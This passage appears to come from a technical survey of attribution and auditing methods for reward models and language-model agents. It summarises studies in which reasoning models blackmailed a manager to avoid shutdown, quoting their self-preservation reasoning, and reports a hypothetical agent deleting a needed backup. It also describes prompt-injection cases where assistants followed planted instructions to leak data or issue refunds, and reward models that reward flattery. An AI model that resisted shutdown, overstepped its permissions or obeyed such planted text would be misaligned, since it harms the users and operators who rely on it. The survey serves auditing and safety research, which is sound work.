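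More recently, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and reported that length, flattery and overconfidence remain issues. They also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models. The studies used different reward models and measures, so they don't settle how common length bias is. An auditor would do well to run the double-rewrite test on the reward model in question.

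Researchers can also use rewrites to train a better explainer. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to say in plain words why a reward model preferred one response, for example because it breaks a solution into steps. They rewrite the losing response to add the named behaviour, which should raise its score, and rewrite the winning response to remove it, which should lower its score. They then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests. The table shows how often explanations of one reward model passed on new response pairs.

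| Source of the explanation | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Testing in both directions partly protects against the typo problem. A rewriting model that always corrects spelling tends to raise both scores, so the explanation fails the test that removes the behaviour. Even so, more than half of the best explainer's explanations failed at least one of the two tests. The explanations sounded plausible enough to come from a capable language model, so plausibility is a poor reason to trust one.

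He and colleagues used the explainer to find six suspicious preferences in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They then retrained the model on pairs in which the worse response had these features. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of whether a reward model rewards such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The explanations made more difference on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data. Both tests measure the reward model, so they don't show whether a policy trained with the repaired version would pad its answers less.

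### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids rewriting by limiting the response to a single token. Ten open reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those based on Gemma about 256,000. All the answers share one prompt, so c(x) can't affect their ranking.

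The rankings differed considerably between models, even those from the same developer. The reward models overvalued common words and gave low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be a side effect of training against harmful responses, where such words often appear. Some preferences may predate that training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value biases to the language models that developers turn into reward models.

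The researchers also tried ranking answers by the log-probabilities of fine-tuned language models, and mostly got common opening words such as "The" and "A". The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. A policy's log-probability is

log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

The first term favours words that were already common before the policy was trained against the reward model. The log-ratio removes this term, so it would allow a fairer comparison between a policy and its reward model. Christian and colleagues add that other prompts might have brought the two rankings closer together. The reward models' low scores for certain groups are good evidence of a flaw in those models. One has to test a chatbot's answers to find out whether it now mentions these groups less often or describes them less favourably.

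### Inside the reward model

Other researchers explain the score by looking at the reward model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, which lets researchers trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports a feature that responds to mathematical symbols, but does not claim that such features cause the model's reasoning.

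*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides direct evidence that this caution is justified. The final layer of a typical reward model computes the score r = w · h + b, where h is a list of activations and w a list of weights. Since h is the sum of contributions from all the earlier components, one can split the score exactly among them. Nadaf compared each component's share with the change in score from replacing its activations with those from the other response in the pair, a method called activation patching.

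If the attribution identified the components that matter, the two rankings of 64 components should agree. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one reward model, Skywork, and −0.03 for another, ArmoRM. For one pair of responses, the attribution gave Skywork's last block of processing units a credit of 5.6, and almost no other component came close. Patching that block had almost no effect, while patching the first block changed the score by 30. The test used only three pairs of responses per reward model, so the exact correlations mean little. But both methods explained the same score, so the disagreement can't come from the choice of target.

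Nadaf also found a direction in Skywork's activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and pushing the activations along it raised the score. But in two test pairs, each with a flattering response and a plain one, Skywork scored the flattering response much lower. Two pairs are too few to generalize about flattery, but they show why a direction that raises the score when activations are pushed along it also needs testing on complete responses. Nadaf suggests removing such a direction from w and leaves open whether a policy trained with the edited reward model would behave differently.

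### Does the agent share the flaw?

Findings about a reward model can support weaker or stronger claims about the agent. The table lists the evidence each claim requires, using flattery as the example.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The training signal has a flaw | Careful rewrites show that flattery raises the score when nothing else changes |
| The agent has probably learned to flatter | Training with this reward was strong enough to matter, and the policy produced flattering responses during training |
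| The agent flatters | Tests of the agent's own responses show flattery, ideally more than before the training |

Most of the studies above support only the first claim, but *Alignment Tampering* (2026) goes a little further. Its reward model preferred responses containing the word "AI" to similar responses without it in 76.9% of pairs, and the implicit reward of a DPO policy favored them in 74.4%. In those 74.4% of pairs, DPO training had raised the probability of the response with "AI", relative to the reference model, more than the probability of the response without it. This alone doesn't show how often the policy wrote the word.

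OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) covers the whole path from reward to behaviour in a case where the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was most common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

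The company then compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison kept the task the same, a shift like c(x) could not have produced this result. OpenAI had already seen the behaviour in its models, so the audit of the reward helped explain a known habit but did not test whether one can predict such habits.

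The reward alone would also have misled an auditor about where to look. OpenAI applied it only under the Nerdy personality, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. An auditor who had found the flaw in the reward might have tested only Nerdy responses and missed the increase in other responses.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with that personality. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become training examples and strengthen the habit. A model could therefore pick up such a habit from an earlier model's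 outputs, even if its own reward model doesn't favour it.

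## What is the output of a language-model agent?

A language-model agent, such as a chatbot that can run commands on a server, writes its actions as text, whereas a game agent picks each action from a fixed list. The language-model agent produces this text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A command to delete a file may take twenty tokens, follow a page of reasoning and be one of fifty commands in the same run. To explain why the agent deleted the file, an auditor first has to decide how much of this text counts as the output.

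### Four targets for one deleted backup

A hypothetical maintenance agent has to free up space on a company's server. It reads a file containing the sentence "Backups older than 30 days are redundant." The agent then writes a tool call that deletes the backup from March. A tool call is text that a program outside the model carries out as a command.

Suppose the call's first token is "delete", with probability 0.96, and the rest of the call, which names the March backup, has probability 0.94 given that token. The whole call then has probability 0.96 · 0.94 ≈ 0.90. Without the sentence about old backups, the agent is almost as likely to write "delete" (0.95), but it often then names an old log file instead. The rest of the original call now has probability 0.53 given "delete", so the whole call has probability 0.95 · 0.53 ≈ 0.50.

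The auditor can also restart the agent from this step many times and let it finish the task. With the sentence, 90% of runs delete the backup at once and half of the rest delete it later, for a total of 95% (0.90 + 0.10 · 0.5). Without the sentence, 50% delete it at once, but the disk soon fills up again and 90% of the rest delete it later, so the total is also 95% (0.50 + 0.50 · 0.9).

Finally, the company copies its backups to a second site at midnight, so a deletion causes damage only if it happens before then. Half of the later deletions happen before midnight.

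| Target | With the sentence | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the whole call | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Share of runs that delete the backup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Share of runs that lose the data for good | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

An auditor who explained the whole call would report that the sentence mattered a lot, and the company might correct the file. An auditor who explained the share of runs that delete the backup would report that the sentence made no difference, and that the company should take away the agent's permission to delete backups. Both are right about the number they explained. The last row shows that, over the whole run, the sentence made the agent delete the backup sooner, often before the company had a second copy.

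The call's probability also depends on its exact wording. If removing the sentence led the agent to use a different command with the same effect, the probability of the original call would fall even though the backup was no safer. Counting deletions over repeated runs avoids this problem but takes more computation. Estimating a rate of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 475 runs.

### The Attribution Contract

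Nguyen argues that an attribution for a generative language model has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question it answers. Nguyen proposes a five-element specification called the Attribution Contract.

| Element | What it specifies | One choice for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | Log-probability of the call |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The agent's reasoning before the call |
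| Output | The token or passage to explain | The whole call |
| Process | How the model generates its output | One token after another |
| Eligible features | Which parts of the input can receive credit | The user's instructions and the files the agent read |

Text that stays fixed remains in the model's input but can't receive credit. The choice of what to fix matters because a model's own earlier words often help predict its next one. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token is eligible for credit, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", since those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt is eligible, most of the credit goes to "black".

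Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking the first kind of result for the second. In the 120-question test mentioned earlier, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit, compared with 25% for the question, 10% for the general instructions and 36% for formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the model's own tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, and their top five tokens overlapped by only 56%.

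Agents often write down their reasoning before they act, so their own text may receive an even larger share of the credit. If the maintenance agent wrote "This backup is redundant, so I'll delete it" just before the call, that sentence could receive nearly all of it. An auditor might then conclude that the file had little to do with the deletion, even though the agent's reasoning came from the file.

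The contract also determines how to test an attribution. According to Nguyen, the test should change only the eligible features, keep fixed everything the attribution kept fixed, and measure the same score. If the attribution explained a passage, the test should measure the new probability of the original passage, since having the model write a new one would test something else. In the backup example, the unchanged deletion rate of 0.95 therefore doesn't refute an attribution of the call's probability, and the fall from 0.90 to 0.50 doesn't support a claim about whole runs.

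An attribution can pass this test and still fail another common check, which is whether its credits add up to the correct total. In one of Nguyen's experiments, the credits missed that total by a median of 47%. Holding the model's choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error to 17%. Even with the 47% error, the rankings predicted the effect of deleting tokens better than random rankings did for 91% of the tokens explained. An auditor who needs only a ranking shouldn't reject one because its credits don't add up.

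### Explaining the next token

The smallest possible output is a single token, and even then the auditor must choose which quantity to explain. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) uses one gradient method to explain three quantities: the logit of a chosen token, the model's whole distribution over next tokens, and its confidence, meaning how sharply that distribution peaks. For each input token, the method measures how strongly a small change to that token could affect the chosen quantity.

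The researchers tested all three versions by removing the highest-ranked input tokens and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the versions that explain the whole distribution or confidence did significantly better than the best established method. They also usually matched or beat the version that explains the correct token's logit, which one would expect to do best on this test. On one model, the scores were 1.86 for confidence, 1.77 for the distribution and 1.68 for the logit, where a higher score means a larger fall.

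The researchers suggest that the model's likely predictions depend on the same input tokens that move the whole distribution. Another possible reason is that logits include a part shared by all tokens, which affects the logit version's scores but not the log-probability in the test.

These scores are never negative, which is a drawback for an audit because a sentence urging the agent to delete the backup and one warning against it can both score high. The confidence map doesn't refer to deletion, so it can't show what the agent was confident about.

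Circuit tracing builds an attribution graph, a network of the model's internal features that lead to an output. Such a graph usually starts from the logits of a few candidate next tokens. A graph for "delete" would therefore explain the choice of command, and the auditor would need another graph for the name of the backup. Neither graph would show whether the agent would have deleted the backup later anyway.

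### Explaining a whole response

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains the probability of an entire response. The method removes random sets of sentences from the documents given to a model and measures the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the response's log-odds based on which sentences remain, and each sentence's weight is its credit. Since a response usually depends on only a few sentences, the fit favours solutions in which most weights are zero. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

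These credits show what led the model to write a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and states something false, that sentence gets the credit even though it doesn't support the statement. A method that looks for supporting evidence might find nothing. An auditor investigating a mistake usually wants to know what led the model to make it.

ContextCite can also explain a selected statement within the response, keeping everything the model wrote before it. For an agent, this can hide the source of a decision. If the maintenance agent has already written that the backup is redundant, removing the original sentence from the file may barely change the probability of the call, because the agent's own text still contains the claim. Explaining the reasoning and the call together would attribute more influence to the sentence in the file.

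Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text without probabilities. For such models, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses scalarizers, functions that turn text into a number. After part of the input is changed, the model writes a new response, and some scalarizers measure how similar it is to the original, for example by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Another uses a separate model to estimate whether one response follows logically from the other. On summaries and question answering, some of these text-only scores led to explanations much like those based on log-probabilities. But people judged some explanations to be more faithful than others that had looked similar in the automated tests.

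Similarity is a risky score for tool calls because a call that deletes the March backup may have almost the same text as one that deletes an expired March log. An auditor who knows which harm to look for can use a simpler score that is 1 for a call that deletes a backup and 0 for any other call. The average of this score over repeated samples is the rate at which the agent deletes a backup.

### Passing credit through earlier text

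Instead of holding the agent's reasoning fixed, an auditor can trace the credit for an action back through it. CAGE, introduced by Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, does this with a graph whose nodes are pieces of text. It applies an ordinary attribution method to each piece that the model wrote, sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. If the matrix A contains these direct credits, the total influence along all paths is

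Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the maintenance agent's reasoning gets 0.8 of its credit from the sentence about old backups and 0.2 from a warning that the disk is full. The call gets 0.7 from the reasoning, 0.1 directly from the sentence and 0.2 directly from the warning. Counting only direct credit, the warning looks twice as important as the sentence. With the credit that passes through the reasoning, the totals are as follows:

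sentence: 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.66

warning: 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.34

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with methods that count only direct credit. They added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and measured how evenly each method spread credit over the relevant sentences. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. In a further 80 comparisons on three datasets, they deleted prompt sentences in order of credit and measured the probability of the original output. The probability fell faster with CAGE's rankings in all 80. These results are strong evidence that direct credit misses part of the prompt's influence, at least when the model reasons in several steps.

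Setting negative credits to zero removes information that a safety audit may need. If another file contains the sentence "Check with the owner before deleting anything", that sentence makes the deletion less likely, so it gets no credit. The auditor wouldn't learn that the agent had read the warning and partly responded to it. This is hard to fix within the method because Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative credits made the results considerably worse. The credits also sum to 1, so they don't show whether removing a credited sentence would lower the call's probability by 0.4 or by 0.004.

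### Forcing an answer or resampling the rest

Some of the clearest evidence that the choice of target matters comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measured the importance of each sentence in such a chain in two ways. The first was to stop the model before and after the sentence and force it to answer immediately, 100 times each. The second was to let the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, keeping only those runs from before it in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. In both cases, the importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers.

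Sentences that carried out a calculation had the largest effect with forced answers, while sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered most with resampling. The two results are compatible because a calculation can supply the answer even if an earlier plan had already made the model almost certain to do it.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was first heading for the wrong answer, 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point didn't reveal the rise, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. The main experiments cover one model and ten difficult problems, so the ranking of sentence types may differ for agents that use tools.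 But an auditor who explains only an agent's next action could miss an early plan in the same way.

Resampling has its own difficulty because a model may later restate what the auditor removed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took runs in which four reasoning models used blackmail and resampled each sentence of the reasoning. If a sentence's content came back later in the run, they resampled again until it no longer did, and only then measured the effect on the model's response.

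Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took about one to four attempts to remove. Removing them changed the distribution of responses by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. If half of all runs ended in blackmail, this would correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects. The simpler measure, which allowed removed content to return, had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

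An auditor who read the transcripts might have named self-preservation as the cause, and these results are evidence against that explanation. They don't rule it out, because a model could be influenced by a goal it doesn't write down. Macar and colleagues call their result suggestive for this reason.

A second experiment shows how an unstated influence can spread through the reasoning. Researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Even if an attribution method attributed the answer entirely to this reasoning,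 that would not show that the hint had no effect.

When an auditor edits an agent's reasoning, the effect also depends on where the new sentences come from. Macar and colleagues tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other runs had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at the point of insertion worked much better, and sometimes stopped the blackmail completely. If a handwritten warning changes nothing, that may only be because it didn't fit the surrounding reasoning.

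### Attributing actions over many steps

Recent work applies these ideas to agents that use tools. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, explain the log-probability of an agent's final action. They reveal the history one part at a time, where a part may be a user's message, a tool's output or the agent's own reasoning. The credit of part i is the change in log-probability when it appears:

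g_i = log p(action | parts 1 to i) − log p(action | parts 1 to i − 1)

They then remove single sentences from the parts with the most credit to find out which sentences mattered. In one case, a user asked an assistant to read an email that contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger, and the assistant followed that instruction. The email received the most credit, and the planted instruction ranked highest within it.

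A Shapley value would average this credit over different orders, but this method calculates it only for the order in which things happened. If two files both contain the claim that old backups are redundant, the first may get all the credit. The evidence for the method is also limited. In 94% of cases, the highest-ranked sentence was one that people had marked as a likely cause, compared with 81% for removing one sentence at a time. But the test used only eight constructed scenarios, and the people were judging what seemed plausible.

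A single action can also involve several decisions with different sources. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel may come from the company's policy, while the booking number comes from the customer. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the auditor's question to write an alternative action that leaves out the part being asked about, such as proceeding without that booking number. It then explains the margin between the actual action and this alternative.

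One experiment tested whether the question matters by changing it while keeping the history and the action the same. The score measured how high the method ranked the correct source, with 1 meaning that it always came first. With the original question, the score was 0.67. With a new question, it was 0.36 when measured against the original source and 0.70 when measured against the source that fitted the new question. A single list of the most important steps would not have shown this difference.

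The method explains the margin in small substitute models because the agent's own model may be inaccessible. On a benchmark of agents' actions, a combination of three such models found the correct source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models tested. Some substitutes did better than the model that took the action. This suggests that the benchmark rewards finding where a policy or number appears in the record, which is useful for an audit but doesn't show what caused the agent to act. The researchers say that their results don't establish causes inside the acting model.

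The same distinction arises when agents store notes from earlier tasks. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) separates a memory's influence on an action from the success of the task. In one example, the memory and the later action stay the same, and only an earlier step changes. The memory gets credit if the agent had only raised the question before receiving it, but not if the agent had already made the decision.

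*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains the result of a whole run by returning to one step, letting the agent decide again and running it to the end many times. The effect of the step is the change in the share of runs that end badly. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The call that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so blaming the call would be a mistake.

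Early steps can look important only because rerunning the agent from them also reruns every later step. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which deciding again still has a statistically significant effect. In the backup example, deciding again at the step with the call would lower the share of deletions only from 1 to 0.95. If every other step had as little effect, the auditor would have to look at things that apply to the whole run, such as the task or the agent's permissions. Shah's tool can also edit the history before rerunning the agent, which is how an auditor would test whether the sentence about old backups affected the decision.

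When two steps cause a failure together, testing them separately counts some of the effect twice. In one of Shah's simulations, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. Redoing the first step also redoes the second, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redoing only the second lowers the rate to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. Together these make 1.61, although the most that redoing both steps can achieve is 0.91. Shapley values divide this total equally:

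½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455 for each step

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. So far the method has been checked against known answers only in simulations like this one. It also requires tools that are safe to run again, so an auditor of the maintenance agent would have to work on a copy of the server, with backups that can safely be lost.

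## Which target fits which safety question?

Redoing a step shows how much the decision made there affected the rest of the run. An auditor may also want to know what prompted the decision, what the agent was trying to achieve, or what its training rewarded. Each candidate target has good arguments for it, and many of the mistakes described so far came from using one target to answer a question that needed another.

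### The arguments for each target

The case for explaining the policy is that the policy produces the action. In *Contrastive Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its cause, and he distinguishes causes from evidence. A star's red-shift is evidence that the star is receding, but the recession explains the red-shift, not the reverse. Similarly, a critic's estimate may help an auditor predict what a PPO agent will do, but the trained agent would act the same way without the critic. To prevent a dangerous action, a developer has to change what the policy responds to.

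The value estimate could help with untested situations. An agent may take thousands of different actions in pursuit of one goal, so an auditor who knew the goal could predict many of them. This argument is strong for a Q-learning agent, because its estimates determine its actions. If an agent has a separate actor, the argument also requires the actor to pursue what the critic values. The actor did not do this in the CoinRun agent that ran past the end wall.

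One argument for explaining the outcome is that the public cares about harm. The road sign had equally large credits for the turn at both junctions, but a wrong turn could end the trip only at the second, so an auditor with limited time should start there. This argument supports explaining the expected harm rather than the return, which may leave the harm out. It also supports averaging over many runs, because the decision to drive a cart at someone is as dangerous when they happen to jump aside as when the cart hits them.

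The reward model matters because a developer may reuse it. Correcting a fault in the reward model could help every agent trained with it, whereas correcting one agent's behaviour leaves the fault in place for the next. Of these targets, though, the reward model provides the least direct evidence about the present agent.

Beechey and colleagues argue for explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions together, because each captures a different aspect of the agent. Their case against relying on a single target is convincing, since the three sets of credits differed in the Mastermind game. But it doesn't establish which of the three results an auditor should use to decide whether the agent is safe to use.

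*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining how it was made. A justification gives reasons why the decision was good, but doesn't necessarily describe how the agent made it. The true action value can justify braking, while an attribution of the policy's output describes what the agent responded to. A car that brakes at a crossing because of a red billboard may be unsafe even if its decision is easy to justify.

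### Why this rather than that?

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same words can express different questions, depending on the alternatives the speaker has in mind and the kind of reason wanted. For example, Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because Eve offered him an apple, but to explain why he ate it rather than refusing, we would look for his motives. Similarly, "Why does blood circulate?" can be answered by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the body, depending on the kind of reason wanted.

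"Why did the agent send the file?" is ambiguous in two ways. The alternative to sending it could be refusing or asking a supervisor, and the reason could be something in the agent's input or something its training rewarded. An auditor has to decide which alternative and which kind of reason they mean before choosing a target.

The choice of foil can remove a cause from the explanation. In an example from the 2017 survey, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. A margin also leaves out shared causes. This is useful when an auditor is asking why the agent chose one option over another, but not when the shared cause is the danger, as with the car's low fuel.

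Some foils are other times or places rather than alternative actions. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, discusses a famine in India that a farmer blames on a drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to store food. Both can be right. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton suggests that a good answer cites a cause with no counterpart in the case used for comparison. If other countries had the same drought, it can't explain why only India had a famine.

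To answer "Why did the car brake today but not yesterday?", an auditor needs yesterday's input as the baseline as well as the margin between braking and going, because the margin alone compares two actions on the same day. With a complete method such as Integrated Gradients, the credits for braking then add up to the difference between the two days. To explain why one agent complied and another refused, the auditor needs to compare the agents.

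Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation needs a foil. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reports that some think all scientific explanations are contrastive, others think none genuinely are, and a third group thinks the dispute is merely linguistic. The 2017 survey agrees that people ask only for contrastive explanations, but also reports Van Bouwel and Weber's objection that people sometimes ask simply how a fact came about, and that the answer should then trace an unbroken chain of causes. Accident investigators often ask this kind of question.

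Van Fraassen also points out that a good contrastive answer can make the event less likely, as long as it makes the event stand out from the alternatives. Suppose an office agent has 13 possible actions. Without a certain message, complying, refusing and asking each have a probability of 0.30, and the other ten actions have 0.01 each. With the message, complying has a probability of 0.28 and each of the other twelve actions has 0.06. The message helps to explain why the agent complied rather than refusing, because it raises the log-probability margin of complying over refusing from 0 to 1.54. But removing the message would raise the probability of complying from 0.28 to 0.30.

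The philosophy of contrastive explanation gives auditors a good reason to state what they are comparing. It supports using margins and advantages as targets for questions about a choice between actions, but not for every audit. People tend to compare what happened with what they expected to happen, and an auditor who does this may overlook a cause that the expected and actual actions share.

### What the Bilodeau theorem rules out

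Even with the right target and foil, an attribution may not show how the agent would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the target is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

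Three hypothetical cars show the problem. Let x measure how close a pedestrian is, where 0 means far away, and let the target be the margin of braking over going. The pedestrian is now at x = 2, and the baseline is x = 0.

| Car | Margin of braking over going | Margin at 0 | Margin at 2 | Credit for closeness | If the pedestrian comes a little closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x / 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | The margin rises |
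| B | 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | +1 | The margin falls |
| C | 1 − x up to x = 1, then x − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The margin rises |

Cars A and B have the same credit, but a closer pedestrian pushes A's decision toward braking and B's away from it. Car C has a credit of zero, although its margin changes twice as fast as A's. Because closeness is the only feature, completeness makes its credit equal the margin at a closeness of 2 minus the margin at a closeness of 0. If the cars had other inputs that didn't affect the margin, linearity would keep the credit for closeness the same.

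Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works in general. For any behaviour near the current input and any credit, there is a model that has both. Suppose an auditor uses the credits alone to decide whether the margin rises or falls as the pedestrian approaches. Specificity and sensitivity are the auditor's success rates for the two kinds of model, each measured on the model where the auditor does worst. The theorem is

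specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the credits is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A particular attribution may still be informative.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline outside the range in question. The possible models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear functions do not, and attributions are reliable for them. The earlier low-fuel car example used linear Q-values, so its credits matched the effects of changing each feature, but this match is not guaranteed for a trained network.

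Choosing a target doesn't remove the limit, because the theorem already assumes that the auditor has chosen a single number to explain, such as a logit, a margin, a value estimate or a reward model's score. A good choice ensures that the credits concern the right number, but it doesn't restrict how that number varies with the inputs.

The theorem appears to matter for real networks, not only for awkward examples like car B. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. None of these models was an agent,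 so the error rates may differ for policies.

Nguyen replies that the theorem doesn't cover the mixture-of-experts model discussed earlier, because Integrated Gradients was not complete on it. This is correct, but losing completeness doesn't make the credits reliable. A more useful qualification is that the theorem concerns small changes near the current input. A feature such as a sentence that is either present or absent can't be varied slightly, but the auditor can remove it and run the agent again.

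For continuous features, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach of querying the model many times. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and the auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. Their formula implies that five random queries detect this sensitivity at least 92% of the time. For ten features together, they estimate that a detection rate of just over 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so an auditor of a complex agent still has to decide which features to test. Attributions can suggest candidates, but a low attribution is a poor reason to rule a feature out.

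### When several explanations fit

An explanation that passes its tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found multiple circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and a single circuit could have multiple interpretations. Several different algorithms also matched the causes and effects inside the same network.

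Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response of requiring only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. This is often enough for an audit. If removing an urgent message reliably stops an agent from sending files, the company can act on that without knowing the one true account of the agent's reasoning. It isn't enough when two explanations make the same predictions for every test so far but different predictions for a new situation. In the original CoinRun levels, "it goes to the coin" and "it goes to the right" predicted the same behaviour, and only moving the coin could distinguish them.

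An explanation can also be accurate but useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that some faithful explanations contain no information beyond the prediction. Its examples of uninformative explanations include the gradient of a piecewise constant function. Suppose a car always takes its highest-scoring action, and an auditor codes the decision as 1 for braking and 0 for going. A small change to the input almost never changes this number, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The margin between the braking and going scores would be a better target.

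### From audit question to target

The table gives a starting point for five common questions. The intervention tests matter more than the attributions, for the reasons above.

| Audit question | Target | Intervention test | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered this action? | Log-odds of the action, or its margin over a named alternative | Change the feature and measure how often the agent takes the action | Whether the action caused harm |
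| Would the agent act otherwise if unobserved? | Log-odds of the action, with signs of observation as the features | Run the same task with and without those signs | What the agent does when it detects observation in some other way |
| What does it pursue? | Value estimates, as a source of hypotheses | Separate goals that coincided in training and see which one the agent follows | What it would pursue in very different situations |
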